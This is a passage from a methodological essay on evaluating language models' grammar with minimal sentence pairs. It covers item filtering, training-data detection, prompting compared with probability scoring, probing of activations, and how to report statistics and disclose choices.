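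There is good reason to doubt that it removed much. Shi and colleagues measured detection by AUC, here the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than a new one. MIN-K% PROB averaged 0.72, against 0.67 for plain perplexity and 0.5 for guessing. Detection got worse as texts got shorter, and their shortest texts had 32 words, while the sentences in RuBLiMP average about 11 tokens. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar (2026)* also describes the original method as unstable on short texts.

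Common words can also give a new text a higher value than a training text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, give the example of a new text containing words like *boys* and *great*, which gets −0.88, and a training text containing words like *erudite* and *conundrum*, which gets −2.94. A filter that drops texts with high values would remove the new text and keep the training text. In their tests on Wikipedia articles, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of new texts caught only 17% to 22% of the training texts.

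Taktasheva and colleagues also chose RuBLiMP's cut-off to leave 1,000 pairs per contrast, rather than by checking how well it detected training data, so its strictness depended partly on the number of candidate pairs. By contrast, when Shi and colleagues looked for copyrighted books in a model's training data, they set their cut-off using books they already knew to be in or out of that data. Wikipedia is a listed training source for about half of the 25 models Taktasheva and colleagues tested, and it is one of the three sources of their test sentences. A Wikipedia sentence older than those models was probably in their training data, even if its words were improbable.

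They chose K = 60 because it lowered scores the most, which they describe as more effective. Shi and colleagues had found K = 20 best for detecting training text. As K rises towards 100, the measure approaches the average log-probability of the whole sentence, which Taktasheva and colleagues used to score the pairs. Selection bias would therefore grow with K. A larger drop might mean that the filter selects more strongly on the scores themselves rather than that it removes more memorised text.

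Besides the problem of rare words, Taktasheva and colleagues concede that their method can mistake training text for new text. They consider it an open question how well such methods detect training text.

Publication dates would provide cleaner evidence of memorisation. Shi and colleagues built their own benchmark from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and after 2023. A tester could take news sentences published after a model's training ended and match them with older sentences on word frequency, length and construction. If the older sentences still had larger margins, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

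### Dropping the items a model gets right

Phang and colleagues applied adversarial filtering, the method described in the previous section, to two tests of whether one sentence follows from another and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered each test with 18 models in turn and then scored all 18 on the remaining items. The experiment shows what can happen when a model is tested on items it helped to choose, although these aren't grammar tests.

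The filtered tests were harder. On one of the inference tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

Filtering also put the model used as the filter at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank after they filtered the test with the same pretrained model. No model's rank improved, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall. The researchers had trained the filtering copy and the tested copy separately on the task, so sharing a pretrained model was enough to cause the drop.

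The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues note that some change is expected, because scores bunch together on a very hard test and a few items can then change a model's rank. That is also a reason not to rank models on such a test. RuBLiMP instead filtered with all 25 of the tested models, which avoids singling out one model but exposes every model to selection on its own probabilities.

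Stronger filter models also left more items on which human annotators disagreed. In a grammar test, some of those items would be faulty pairs. Suppose 50 pairs out of 1,000 are faulty, and a model passes 95% of the sound pairs and half of the faulty ones. If the tester keeps only the pairs that the model fails, about 48 sound pairs and 25 faulty ones remain, so the share of faulty pairs rises from 5% to about a third. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filter models might be fairer to individual models, but they don't expect it to solve the problem of disputed labels.

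### Selecting items for a narrower purpose

Testers sometimes have a good reason to select items by how models score them, for example to find out which of two models judges sentences more like people do. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, the researchers began with 90 random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit and asked people which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. On average, two of the nine models agreed on 84.5% of the pairs, and the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

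The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models strongly disagreed. For example, GPT-2 gives *Where is Vernon Roche when you need him* a much higher probability than *Rust is generally caused by salt and sand*. The model ELECTRA ranks the two sentences the other way, as did all ten people who saw the pair. With 360 such pairs, many differences between models became significant, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa agreed most closely with people.

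Accuracy on such pairs doesn't measure how good the models are overall. When two models disagree, exactly one of them matches a given person's choice, so their accuracies always average 50%. Comparing them is still informative. If a tester filters a grammar test by keeping every pair on which two models disagree, the dropped pairs can't affect the difference between the models' scores, because both models got each of those pairs right or both got it wrong.

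Suppose models A and B disagree on 10% of a validated set and A is right on 70% of those pairs. A then leads by 40 points on the disagreements and by 4 points on the full set. Testers can convert one lead into the other only if they keep all the disagreements or a random sample of them. The Reddit experiment kept the most extreme ones, so we can't convert its results this way.

Another reason to filter items with a model is to study what causes its preferences. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested GPT-2 on openings such as *The flower by the bed is*, after which *blooming* suits the flower and *made* suits the bed. Four of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another, usually link a verb to its subject. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the wrong noun and measured how much GPT-2's preference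 for the word that suits the subject fell. They dropped 2 of their 48 items because GPT-2 lacked that preference to begin with.

They scaled the preference so that 1 is as strong as in a sentence with only the subject noun (*The flower is*) and 0 is as weak as in one with only the other noun (*The bed is*). It averaged 0.94 before the intervention and 0.72 after. They also intervened on randomly chosen heads using the same items, so the item selection affects both interventions.

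The average of 0.94 is a less suitable measure of how well GPT-2 identifies subjects, because the researchers removed items on which it did badly. They kept *The apple near the cabinet is*, which scored 3.97, although by their published values it also fails their rule. Without that item the average would be 0.87, and with all 48 items it would be 0.85. GPT-2 favours the subject on all three averages, but the exact figure depends on three items.

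### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have kept only the low-perplexity sentences in a grammar test and measured how the scores changed. The previous section's equations predict higher accuracy if the filter uses the grammatical sentence's perplexity, but we can't use them to work out whether the rise in a real test would be one point or fifteen.

The experiment would take little work to run on Russian, because Taktasheva and colleagues released their pool of 7.2 million pairs with the models' scores and MIN-K% PROB values. A researcher could keep the most probable grammatical sentences in each contrast and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on random draws, as Taktasheva and colleagues did for the least probable ones. Ratings from Russian speakers would then show whether the most probable sentences were more natural.

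### How to select items instead

A tester who wants natural sentences should start with the naturalness ratings that speakers gave during validation, and drop templates or items rated below a set level. These ratings may correlate with a model's probabilities, because odd content lowers both, but they aren't affected by the quirks of a particular model, such as having memorised a sentence from a novel.

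Testers can also select items by the form of the sentences. Hu and colleagues did this when they kept the pairs that needed the fewest character changes, as did the researchers who removed the ambiguous *John's talking to* items from the parasitic-gap test.

When there are too many sentences for people to rate, a language model can provide rough plausibility ratings. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, asked several models to rate sentences from 1 to 7 and collected 20 ratings for each sentence. When GPT-4 was given examples written for each of four datasets, its average ratings had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with people's. The correlation between two halves of the human raters ranged from 0.87 to 0.94.

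GPT-4's ratings worked well for discarding implausible sentences, though on one dataset a reasonably reliable cut-off kept only about half. The ratings weren't precise enough to show that two sentences, such as *The nurse fetched the patient* and *The nurse fetched the intern*, were equally plausible. A tester can therefore use such ratings to remove a sentence like *The shirt had been recently sharpened*, but should ask people to rate the sentences when matching the plausibility of two experimental conditions.

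Models newer than GPT-4 may manage the finer task, and the tester can check by having people rate a sample. Amouyal and colleagues used human ratings of a tenth of each dataset, with a minimum of 15 sentences, to choose a model and prompt and to convert the model's ratings to the human scale. The rating model should also be unrelated to the tested ones, because a related model's ratings might share some of their quirks.

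Testers can also select items by word frequency and vocabulary coverage. If a verb is missing from a model's training text, an item on that verb's agreement tests vocabulary as well as grammar. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models on English alone or on English together with Spanish, Chinese or Dutch. They kept only the test items whose words occurred in the baseline training text. This rule uses a word list that the tester can publish, rather than any model's sentence probabilities.

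A tester could require more than one occurrence, such as 20 occurrences of each form of the critical word. If the training text is secret, the tester can estimate frequencies from a large public corpus. With a stricter threshold, the test will cover only common words, so the tester can't extend the result to rare ones. A vocabulary rule also doesn't fix other faults in the test. For example, Zeng and colleagues report that models trained only on English scored higher than expected on the Spanish grammar pairs because sentence length was linked to correctness.

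A tester who drops a sentence for any reason should drop its whole matched set, including its partner and its counterparts in the other conditions. The tester has to drop the same set for every model, as in the intersection filtering that Yang and colleagues used in their study of function words.

If a pool of sentence pairs is so large that a language model has to filter it by probability, the tester should choose a filter model whose developer, base model and training text differ from those of the models under test. The filter should use the average log-probability of the two sentences in each pair, which favours neither sentence as long as their log-probabilities vary equally across pairs. The tester can check these assumptions on a pilot set by correlating the filter's averages with each tested model's margins, separately for each construction.

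In the previous section's worked example, that correlation is 0.5 when a model filters on its own probability for the grammatical sentence, and zero when it filters on the pair's average. A value near zero means the filter should hardly change the average margin. A clearly positive or negative value is a warning that the filter may change it, although the correlation may partly reflect real knowledge, for example if the model grasps a rule better with common words.

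The tester should fix the cut-off before scoring any model on the test pairs, then report the unfiltered result alongside results at several cut-offs. The table shows such a report for the worked example, where the model's true preference is 1 bit throughout. The middle column shows the results when the tester filters by the model's own probabilities and keeps the most probable grammatical sentences. The last column shows the results for a filter unrelated to the margins.

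| Share of pairs dropped | Accuracy, model's own probabilities | Accuracy, unrelated filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| 10% | 68% | 64% |
| 25% | 72% | 64% |
| 50% | 79% | 64% |

A filter may legitimately change the score by removing faulty pairs. But if only a small share of the pairs are faulty and the filter removes them first, the score should change mostly at the start and then level off. If it is still climbing after half the pairs are gone, the tester should base any claim about grammatical knowledge on the full, unfiltered set and have speakers check a sample of the removed pairs.

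## Checking a score against other evidence and reporting it

A tester can check a pair accuracy by asking the model which sentences are grammatical, finding which words produced the margins, examining the model's internal activations, or looking at the sentences it writes. None of these methods measures quite the same thing as a probability comparison, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the pair accuracy is wrong.

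### Asking the model directly

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, and the researchers asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time. One of them, davinci3, called almost every sentence grammatical, so it was nearly always right about the grammatical sentences and nearly always wrong about the others. The models were also inconsistent. On average, about two of the ten answers about a sentence differed from the model's most common answer. Dentella and colleagues took these results as a reason to doubt that language models know grammar as people do.

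Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that asking a model about a sentence's grammar tests both whether it has learned the rule and whether it can report what the rule implies for that sentence. They tested six models with both prompts and sentence probabilities, using 735 pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym, another collection of grammar tests. Comparing sentence probabilities nearly always gave the best accuracy. Models that did better than chance when asked about one sentence at a time were more accurate when the question showed both sentences. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers correlated with the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad result from prompting can't establish that a model lacks a rule.

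The wording of the question matters too. Dentella and colleagues let the models answer freely but made people press one of two keys. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then scored higher than people did, measured against the original labels. davinci3 lost the bias but stayed near chance, although its sentence probabilities had given almost perfect results on matched pairs. Some of the labels are open to dispute. For example, 43% of the people accepted *Gary still perhaps drives to work*, which Dentella and colleagues count as ungrammatical.

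These experiments used models that are now old. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on MultiBLiMP, the collection of agreement pairs in 101 languages. The table shows the largest model tested from each family, after post-training (the further training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant).

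| Model | Sentence probabilities | Asked which sentence is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya | 74.6% | 54.8% |

Prompting gives lower scores for five of the six models, though the gap is small for Qwen 3.5. For Gemma 4, prompting gives the higher score. This may partly reflect how Chen and Jumelet scored the sentences. They gave the base models (the versions before post-training) plain text, but put the sentences in a chat format for the post-trained models. Gemma 4 scored 85.6% before post-training and 76.1% after, so the drop could come from the post-training, the chat format or both. Scoring the post-trained model on plain text as well would separate the two effects.

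### Order consistency

Babarytskyi and colleagues asked their 19 models which sentence in each Ukrainian pair was correct, labelling the sentences A and B. They asked twice, swapping the sentences the second time, and measured what they call order consistency, the share of pairs for which a model chose the same sentence both times. A model that picks letters at random scores about 50%, and one that always picks the same letter scores 0%. Ten of the 19 models scored below 5%.

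Instruction training affected scores more than model size did. All the base models scored below 20%, including two with 12 billion parameters, and all four models that scored above 60% had received instruction training.

Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that for an inconsistent model, prompted accuracy measures a preference for a position rather than knowledge of grammar. Their scoring method partly avoids this problem, however. They computed how much more probable the letter of the correct sentence was than the other letter, on a log scale, and averaged the result over the two orders. Let *g* be the model's preference for the correct sentence and *b* its preference for the letter A. Then

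correct sentence is A: g + b

correct sentence is B: g − b

average: g

If *g* is 0.5 bits and *b* is 3 bits, the two values are 3.5 and −2.5 bits. The model's answer is A both times, which is inconsistent, but the pair still counts as correct because the average is positive (0.5 bits).

This explains a result that Babarytskyi and colleagues treat as an illusion. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model had an order consistency of only 19% but a prompted accuracy of 84.6%, the third highest in the study. The base version of Lapa was never consistent and still scored 75.8%. If only position mattered, both should have scored around 50%. The letter probabilities must therefore have carried information about the sentences, even though the more probable letter was usually the same in both orders.

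The averaging requires access to those probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew this access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Without the probabilities, the tester sees only the letter, and a model that always answers A gets exactly half the questions right. A score of 50% could mean that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested or that it is strongly biased toward A.

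When only the model's answers are available, the tester should ask about every pair in both orders and report the shares that the model got right both times, wrong both times, and inconsistent. Accuracy on the consistent pairs alone overstates how well the model does, because a pair is consistent only when *g* is larger than *b* in size, so these are the pairs on which the model has the clearest preference. The Gemma model got all of its consistent pairs right, but they were only 19% of the test. Chen and Jumelet balanced the positions over the whole test but asked about each pair in only one order, so the 57.3% for Llama 3 could reflect weak grammar or a habit of giving the same answer.

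Of the four Ukrainian models above 60% consistency, three showed no significant difference between prompted and probability accuracy, and the fourth did somewhat better on probabilities. The instruction-trained version of Lapa, just below the cut-off at 57%, scored 98.6% when prompted and 88.6% on probabilities. Its prompted score may be higher because the probabilities reflect everyday usage, whereas the question was about the standard language.

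### Which words produced the margin

A model can also give the grammatical sentence a higher probability because of words unrelated to the error. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, checked for this in four base models. They put both sentences of a pair in a prompt that labelled each one, made a second prompt with the sentences swapped, and compared the perplexities token by token. They then calculated how much of the difference came from the decisive words, such as the reflexive pronoun in a test of agreement.

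On the two sets they took from BLiMP, the decisive words explained at most half of the difference once the researchers adjusted for the contribution of a typical token. High accuracy didn't go with a high share. Prins and colleagues conclude that the decisive words never fully account for the difference and that the models rely on other cues as well. (The "never" is too strong, because they also report that these words sometimes explained all of it in a test of ambiguous sentences.)

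The decisive words shouldn't account for the whole score difference between two sentences, even in a model with perfect grammar, because changing a verb also changes the probabilities of the words after it. In the first section's example, the verb contributed only four of the five bits, although the two sentences differed only in grammar. The study's results are also harder to interpret because the second sentence in the prompts repeats most of the first, so the model can partly copy it. The study therefore shows that other words affect the scores, but not that the models used the wrong cues.

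A tester can run a simpler check on the pairs themselves. When the two sentences have matching tokens, the margin is a sum of differences, one for each position:

margin = Σ [log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) − log P(w′ₜ | w′₁ … w′ₜ₋₁)]

Here *w* and *w′* are the tokens of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence. The differences should keep their signs so that unrelated fluctuations can cancel. Suppose a test of agreement has an average margin of 7 bits, with 1 bit from the verb and 6 from the adverb after it. The model passes easily, but the tester should find out why the adverb contributes so much before concluding anything about agreement. This would be much less of a concern if the verb contributed 6 bits and the adverb 1.

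### Looking inside the model

A language model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it predicts anything. If grammatical and ungrammatical sentences produce systematically different activations, a simple classifier called a probe can learn to tell them apart. A probe classifies one sentence at a time, which critics said string probabilities can't do.

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books, along with a damaged copy of each, and used no linguists' examples. They damaged the copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probes learned to separate the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the last token. Claude Opus 4.6, asked to judge a sample, accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged copies.

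Probes trained for six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters were tested on BLiMP, whose errors are far subtler than shuffled words. The probes identified the grammatical sentence in 80% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% to 80% for log-probabilities. The gap was larger when sentences were scored individually, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79 for the probes and 0.58 to 0.62 for log-probability (0.5 means no separation).

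The advantage varied a lot by construction. These are pair accuracies for the largest model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Phenomenon | Log-probability per token | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Words like *ever* | 71% | 91% |
| Quantifiers | 62% | 84% |
| Islands | 65% | 78% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 83% | 95% |
| Reflexive agreement | 99% | 98% |
| Ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) | 82% | 74% |

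Wang and colleagues used the mean log-probability per token because it performed better than the sum, so length normalisation doesn't explain the probes' lead. Plausibility is unlikely to explain it either, since the probes did worse than log-probability on pairs of grammatical sentences where only one made sense, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*.

Li and Kim used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations of the grammatical training sentences, did the same for the ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

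θ = average(grammatical) − average(ungrammatical)

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activations, after centring, point toward θ rather than away from it. The researchers trained this probe on the linguists' examples in LI-Adger and tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. They counted a set as a success if accuracy was at least five points higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was statistically significant. The probe succeeded on 13% of the sets with the smallest model and 94% with the largest Qwen model.

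They also tested where in the sentence the difference appears. Probes worked at the critical word and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word just before the critical word, where both sentences could still be grammatical. This makes it less likely that the probes relied on an accidental difference in how the sentences began.

Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than their ungrammatical partners, so a probe might be detecting probability rather than grammaticality. To test this, Li and Kim trained probes on the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones, drawn from sets other than the one they were testing. A probe that learned only probability from this data would classify probable sentences as ungrammatical, and should do worse than chance on an ordinary test. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model,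 and in some it rose.

That is good evidence that the probes detect more than probability. But they started from an average accuracy of only 66.6% in English for five of the strongest models, so a drop of about three points removes roughly a fifth of their lead over chance. Plausibility also had a small effect, as probes trained on sensible sentences lost about one point on average when tested on nonsensical ones.

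Neither study shows that the models use this information when they predict words, because a probe can find a pattern that has no effect on the output. Li and Kim suggest that some grammatical information may never reach the output probabilities, which would explain why probes and probabilities do well on different constructions. To show that a model uses a pattern, researchers would have to alter the pattern and see whether the predictions change, as Desai and Nair did with fillers.

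To check a particular score, the tester should train the probe on other constructions and apply it to the test sentences. If accuracy is low but the probe works well, the pairs or the scoring method may be failing to detect something the model has learned. If the probe also fails, the tester can conclude little, because a probe this simple can miss information that the model encodes.

### What the model writes

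A model that has learned a rule should also follow it in its own sentences, but its generated text and its accuracy on minimal pairs can change separately. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small models on up to 10 million words of speech to children, then rewarded them for producing sentences that would draw a certain kind of response from a parent. In one version, the response had to reuse the child's sentence structure, as when a child says *I eat* and the parent replies *Mommy eats too*.

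The researchers estimate that this reward raised the share of generated sentences that were grammatical by 7.7 percentage points in models trained on 1 million words and by 6.0 points in those trained on 10 million. Rewarding sentences that would not lead a parent to ask *what?* gave gains of 5.0 and 3.1 points. None of the parent-based rewards reliably improved pair accuracy on BLiMP or Zorro. An artificial reward that directly penalised grammatical errors improved both the generated sentences and pair accuracy, so the pair tests could detect an improvement.

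One explanation is that the reward shifted the models towards messages they already expressed well. In Hu and colleagues' account, the share of grammatical sentences in a text depends on which messages the writer chooses as well as on how often the writer makes errors, so this shift would improve the output. It need not change the margins, because the probability of the message cancels when the two sentences of a minimal pair are compared. Shorter sentences alone don't explain the improvement, because the estimates allow for length.

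The tests may also have covered the wrong rules. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi point out that BLiMP and Zorro overlap only partly with the mistakes children make, and the rewards act only on the model's own mistakes. Collecting the errors in the generated sentences and writing minimal pairs for them would help decide between the two explanations. Automatic classifiers judged the generated sentences, so people should also check a sample.

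### Is likelihood the same as correctness?

The most general objection to minimal pairs is that they measure how likely a sentence is, not whether it is grammatical. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argue that people distinguish the two. Speakers can recognise that a sentence with several nested clauses is correct even though hardly anyone would say it, and that *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* is wrong even though the error is common. A language model outputs only next-token probabilities. On this view, a preference for the grammatical sentence shows that the model assigns it a higher probability, but nothing in the output shows whether the model also distinguishes correctness from likelihood.

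Ziv and colleagues also call the usual test "extremely lenient". A model passes a pair however small its margin, and can pass every pair while giving many ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than unrelated grammatical ones. They don't think prompting helps, because they see no particular reason to think a model's answers draw on an internal notion of correctness. They still use minimal pairs where likelihood and acceptability roughly agree, to ask what a learner without strong built-in grammar could learn from a given amount of text.

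The point about leniency is right for a single pair. If a model picked between two verb forms in proportion to their probabilities, it would choose the wrong one 48% of the time with a margin of 0.1 bits and 3% of the time with a margin of 5 bits, yet both pairs count as passes. Over thousands of varied pairs, even small margins need an explanation if they nearly always favor the correct form, but the explanation could be a shortcut of the kind found in BLiMP. Reporting margins and running simple baseline models answers much of this objection.

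The claim about correctness is harder to test with probabilities. Ziv and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that research on the inner workings of models might eventually uncover a notion of correctness, and two probing papers followed in May and July. Li and Kim's reversed training shows that activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that isn't just probability. Wang and colleagues found that probe scores correlate only modestly with log-probabilities (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP). It is therefore no longer reasonable to assume that language models represent only likelihood.

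The probes don't yet show that models have the distinction people have. The researchers chose the labels and trained the probes to find them, and a probe that is right two times out of three is far less reliable than a speaker's judgment. The two kinds of sentence in the argument would make a better test than BLiMP as a whole. A probe trained on other constructions would have to accept correct sentences with nested clauses and reject common errors like *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*, judging each sentence on its own. Neither paper reports this test. A probe that passed it where log-probability fails would answer most of the objection, especially if changing the same activations also changed what the model wrote.

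### Reporting results by phenomenon, with margins

An overall percentage depends on how many pairs the test contains for each construction. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model scored 80% overall on the Ukrainian test, but 100% on subject-verb agreement and 27% on the vocative. If the test had contained twice as many vocative pairs, the same model would have scored 71% overall. Researchers should report the accuracy and number of pairs for each construction, and whether the overall figure weights constructions or pairs equally.

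Even within a single construction, an average score can hide large differences between items. The Ukrainian test has 46 groups of pairs on borrowings from Russian, and the average score on them is 77%. Half of the groups scored above about 89% on average across the models, but seven scored below 50%, mostly because the "wrong" expression is the one people normally use.

Margins show how secure the passes are. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the related point that the strength of a preference within a pair can reveal graded knowledge that matches human judgments. Chen and Jumelet found margins useful when they compared Gemma 4 before and after post-training. The model lost 14.5% of the pairs and gained 2.9%, a net loss of 11.6 points. Among the pairs it had originally passed, the median margin was 5.0 for those it later lost and 8.0 for those it kept. A tester should report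 the median margin and the middle half of the margins for each construction, since a few huge values can distort the average.

### Intervals that respect shared templates

The usual confidence interval for a percentage assumes that the pairs are independent. The Gemma model passed 80 of the 300 vocative pairs, which gives a 95% interval of 22% to 32%. But the pairs are not independent, because all 300 use the same eight sentence frames with different names.

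Statisticians measure this with the correlation between results from the same group, ρ (rho). With groups of *m* pairs each, the variance of the score is larger than it would be for independent pairs by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is 300/8 = 37.5. If ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 8.3, so the 300 pairs would give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval would then be 15% to 43%. The 0.2 is invented, but a tester can estimate the real ρ from the results.

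The simplest way to account for shared templates is a cluster bootstrap. The tester randomly draws as many whole templates as the original test contains, with replacement, and computes the accuracy. The tester repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Chen and Jumelet did the same with languages in place of templates. With only eight templates, the bootstrap usually gives intervals that are too narrow, so it is better to also report the accuracy for each template.

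A mixed-effects logistic regression does a similar job when pairs share both templates and words. It estimates the chance of passing a pair while letting each template and each word raise or lower that chance. Dentella and colleagues used such models because they had asked about each sentence ten times. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi used one because sentences from the same generation run are not independent.

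The right width for an interval depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues give intervals for BLiMP accuracy as narrow as 0.79 to 0.79, which is about what 67,000 independent pairs would produce. Such an interval is fair for predicting a model's score on more sentences from the same 67 templates, but much too narrow for a claim about English grammar, because the templates themselves are a small sample of that grammar.

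### Comparing two models on the same pairs

When two models take the same test, the pairs that both pass or both fail reveal no difference between them. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs on which they disagree. If the first model alone passes *b* pairs and the second alone passes *c*, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Babarytskyi and colleagues used this test to compare Lapa with the Gemma model that its developers started from. Lapa alone passed 164 pairs and Gemma alone passed 37, so χ² = (127 − 1)²/201 ≈ 79. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance among independent pairs. Lapa's lead is 127 pairs out of 1,444, or 8.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6.9 to 10.7. The size of the lead is worth reporting too, because with enough pairs even a trivial difference becomes significant.

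McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs, but 88 of the 127 pairs in Lapa's lead are vocatives built on the same eight frames. A tester can instead treat each frame as one unit, swap the two models' results for whole frames in every possible combination, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Eight frames allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.8%. The difference may still be real and large, but eight frames can't justify the extreme certainty that McNemar's test suggests.

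When the models disagree on fewer than about 25 pairs, the tester should use the exact binomial version of the test. Testing many models and constructions requires another correction. Nineteen models tested on six constructions give 114 results, and if there were no real effects, about six would still be significant at the 5% level. Li and Kim used the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests.

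### What to disclose

Someone else should be able to repeat the test from the report and the released files. A complete report covers the following choices:

- **Model:** the exact version, whether it is a base or post-trained model, the tokeniser, the number format, and any check for invalid scores.
- **Pairs:** where they came from, how many there are for each construction and template, and whether the model could have seen them in training.
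- **Validation:** who judged the pairs, how many they judged, how often they agreed, and what the tester removed as a result.
- **Selection:** any filter, with its cut-off and the unfiltered results.
- **Score:** whole sentence or critical region, sum or mean, how the tester treated the first token, and any text or chat format placed before the sentence.
- **Conditions:** which quantities the tester compared, and the direct margins alongside any difference-in-differences.
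- **Results:** accuracy and margins for each construction, with separate figures for pairs of equal and unequal token counts.
- **Uncertainty:** the unit that the intervals and tests treat as independent, and the number of comparisons.
- **Prompting, if used:** the full wording, both orders, the order consistency, and whether the score came from letter probabilities or from the answers alone.
- **Timing:** which of these choices the tester made before seeing any scores.

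The released files should include the log-probability of every token in every sentence. Other researchers can then try a different score, region or filter without running the model again, even if its developer has withdrawn it.
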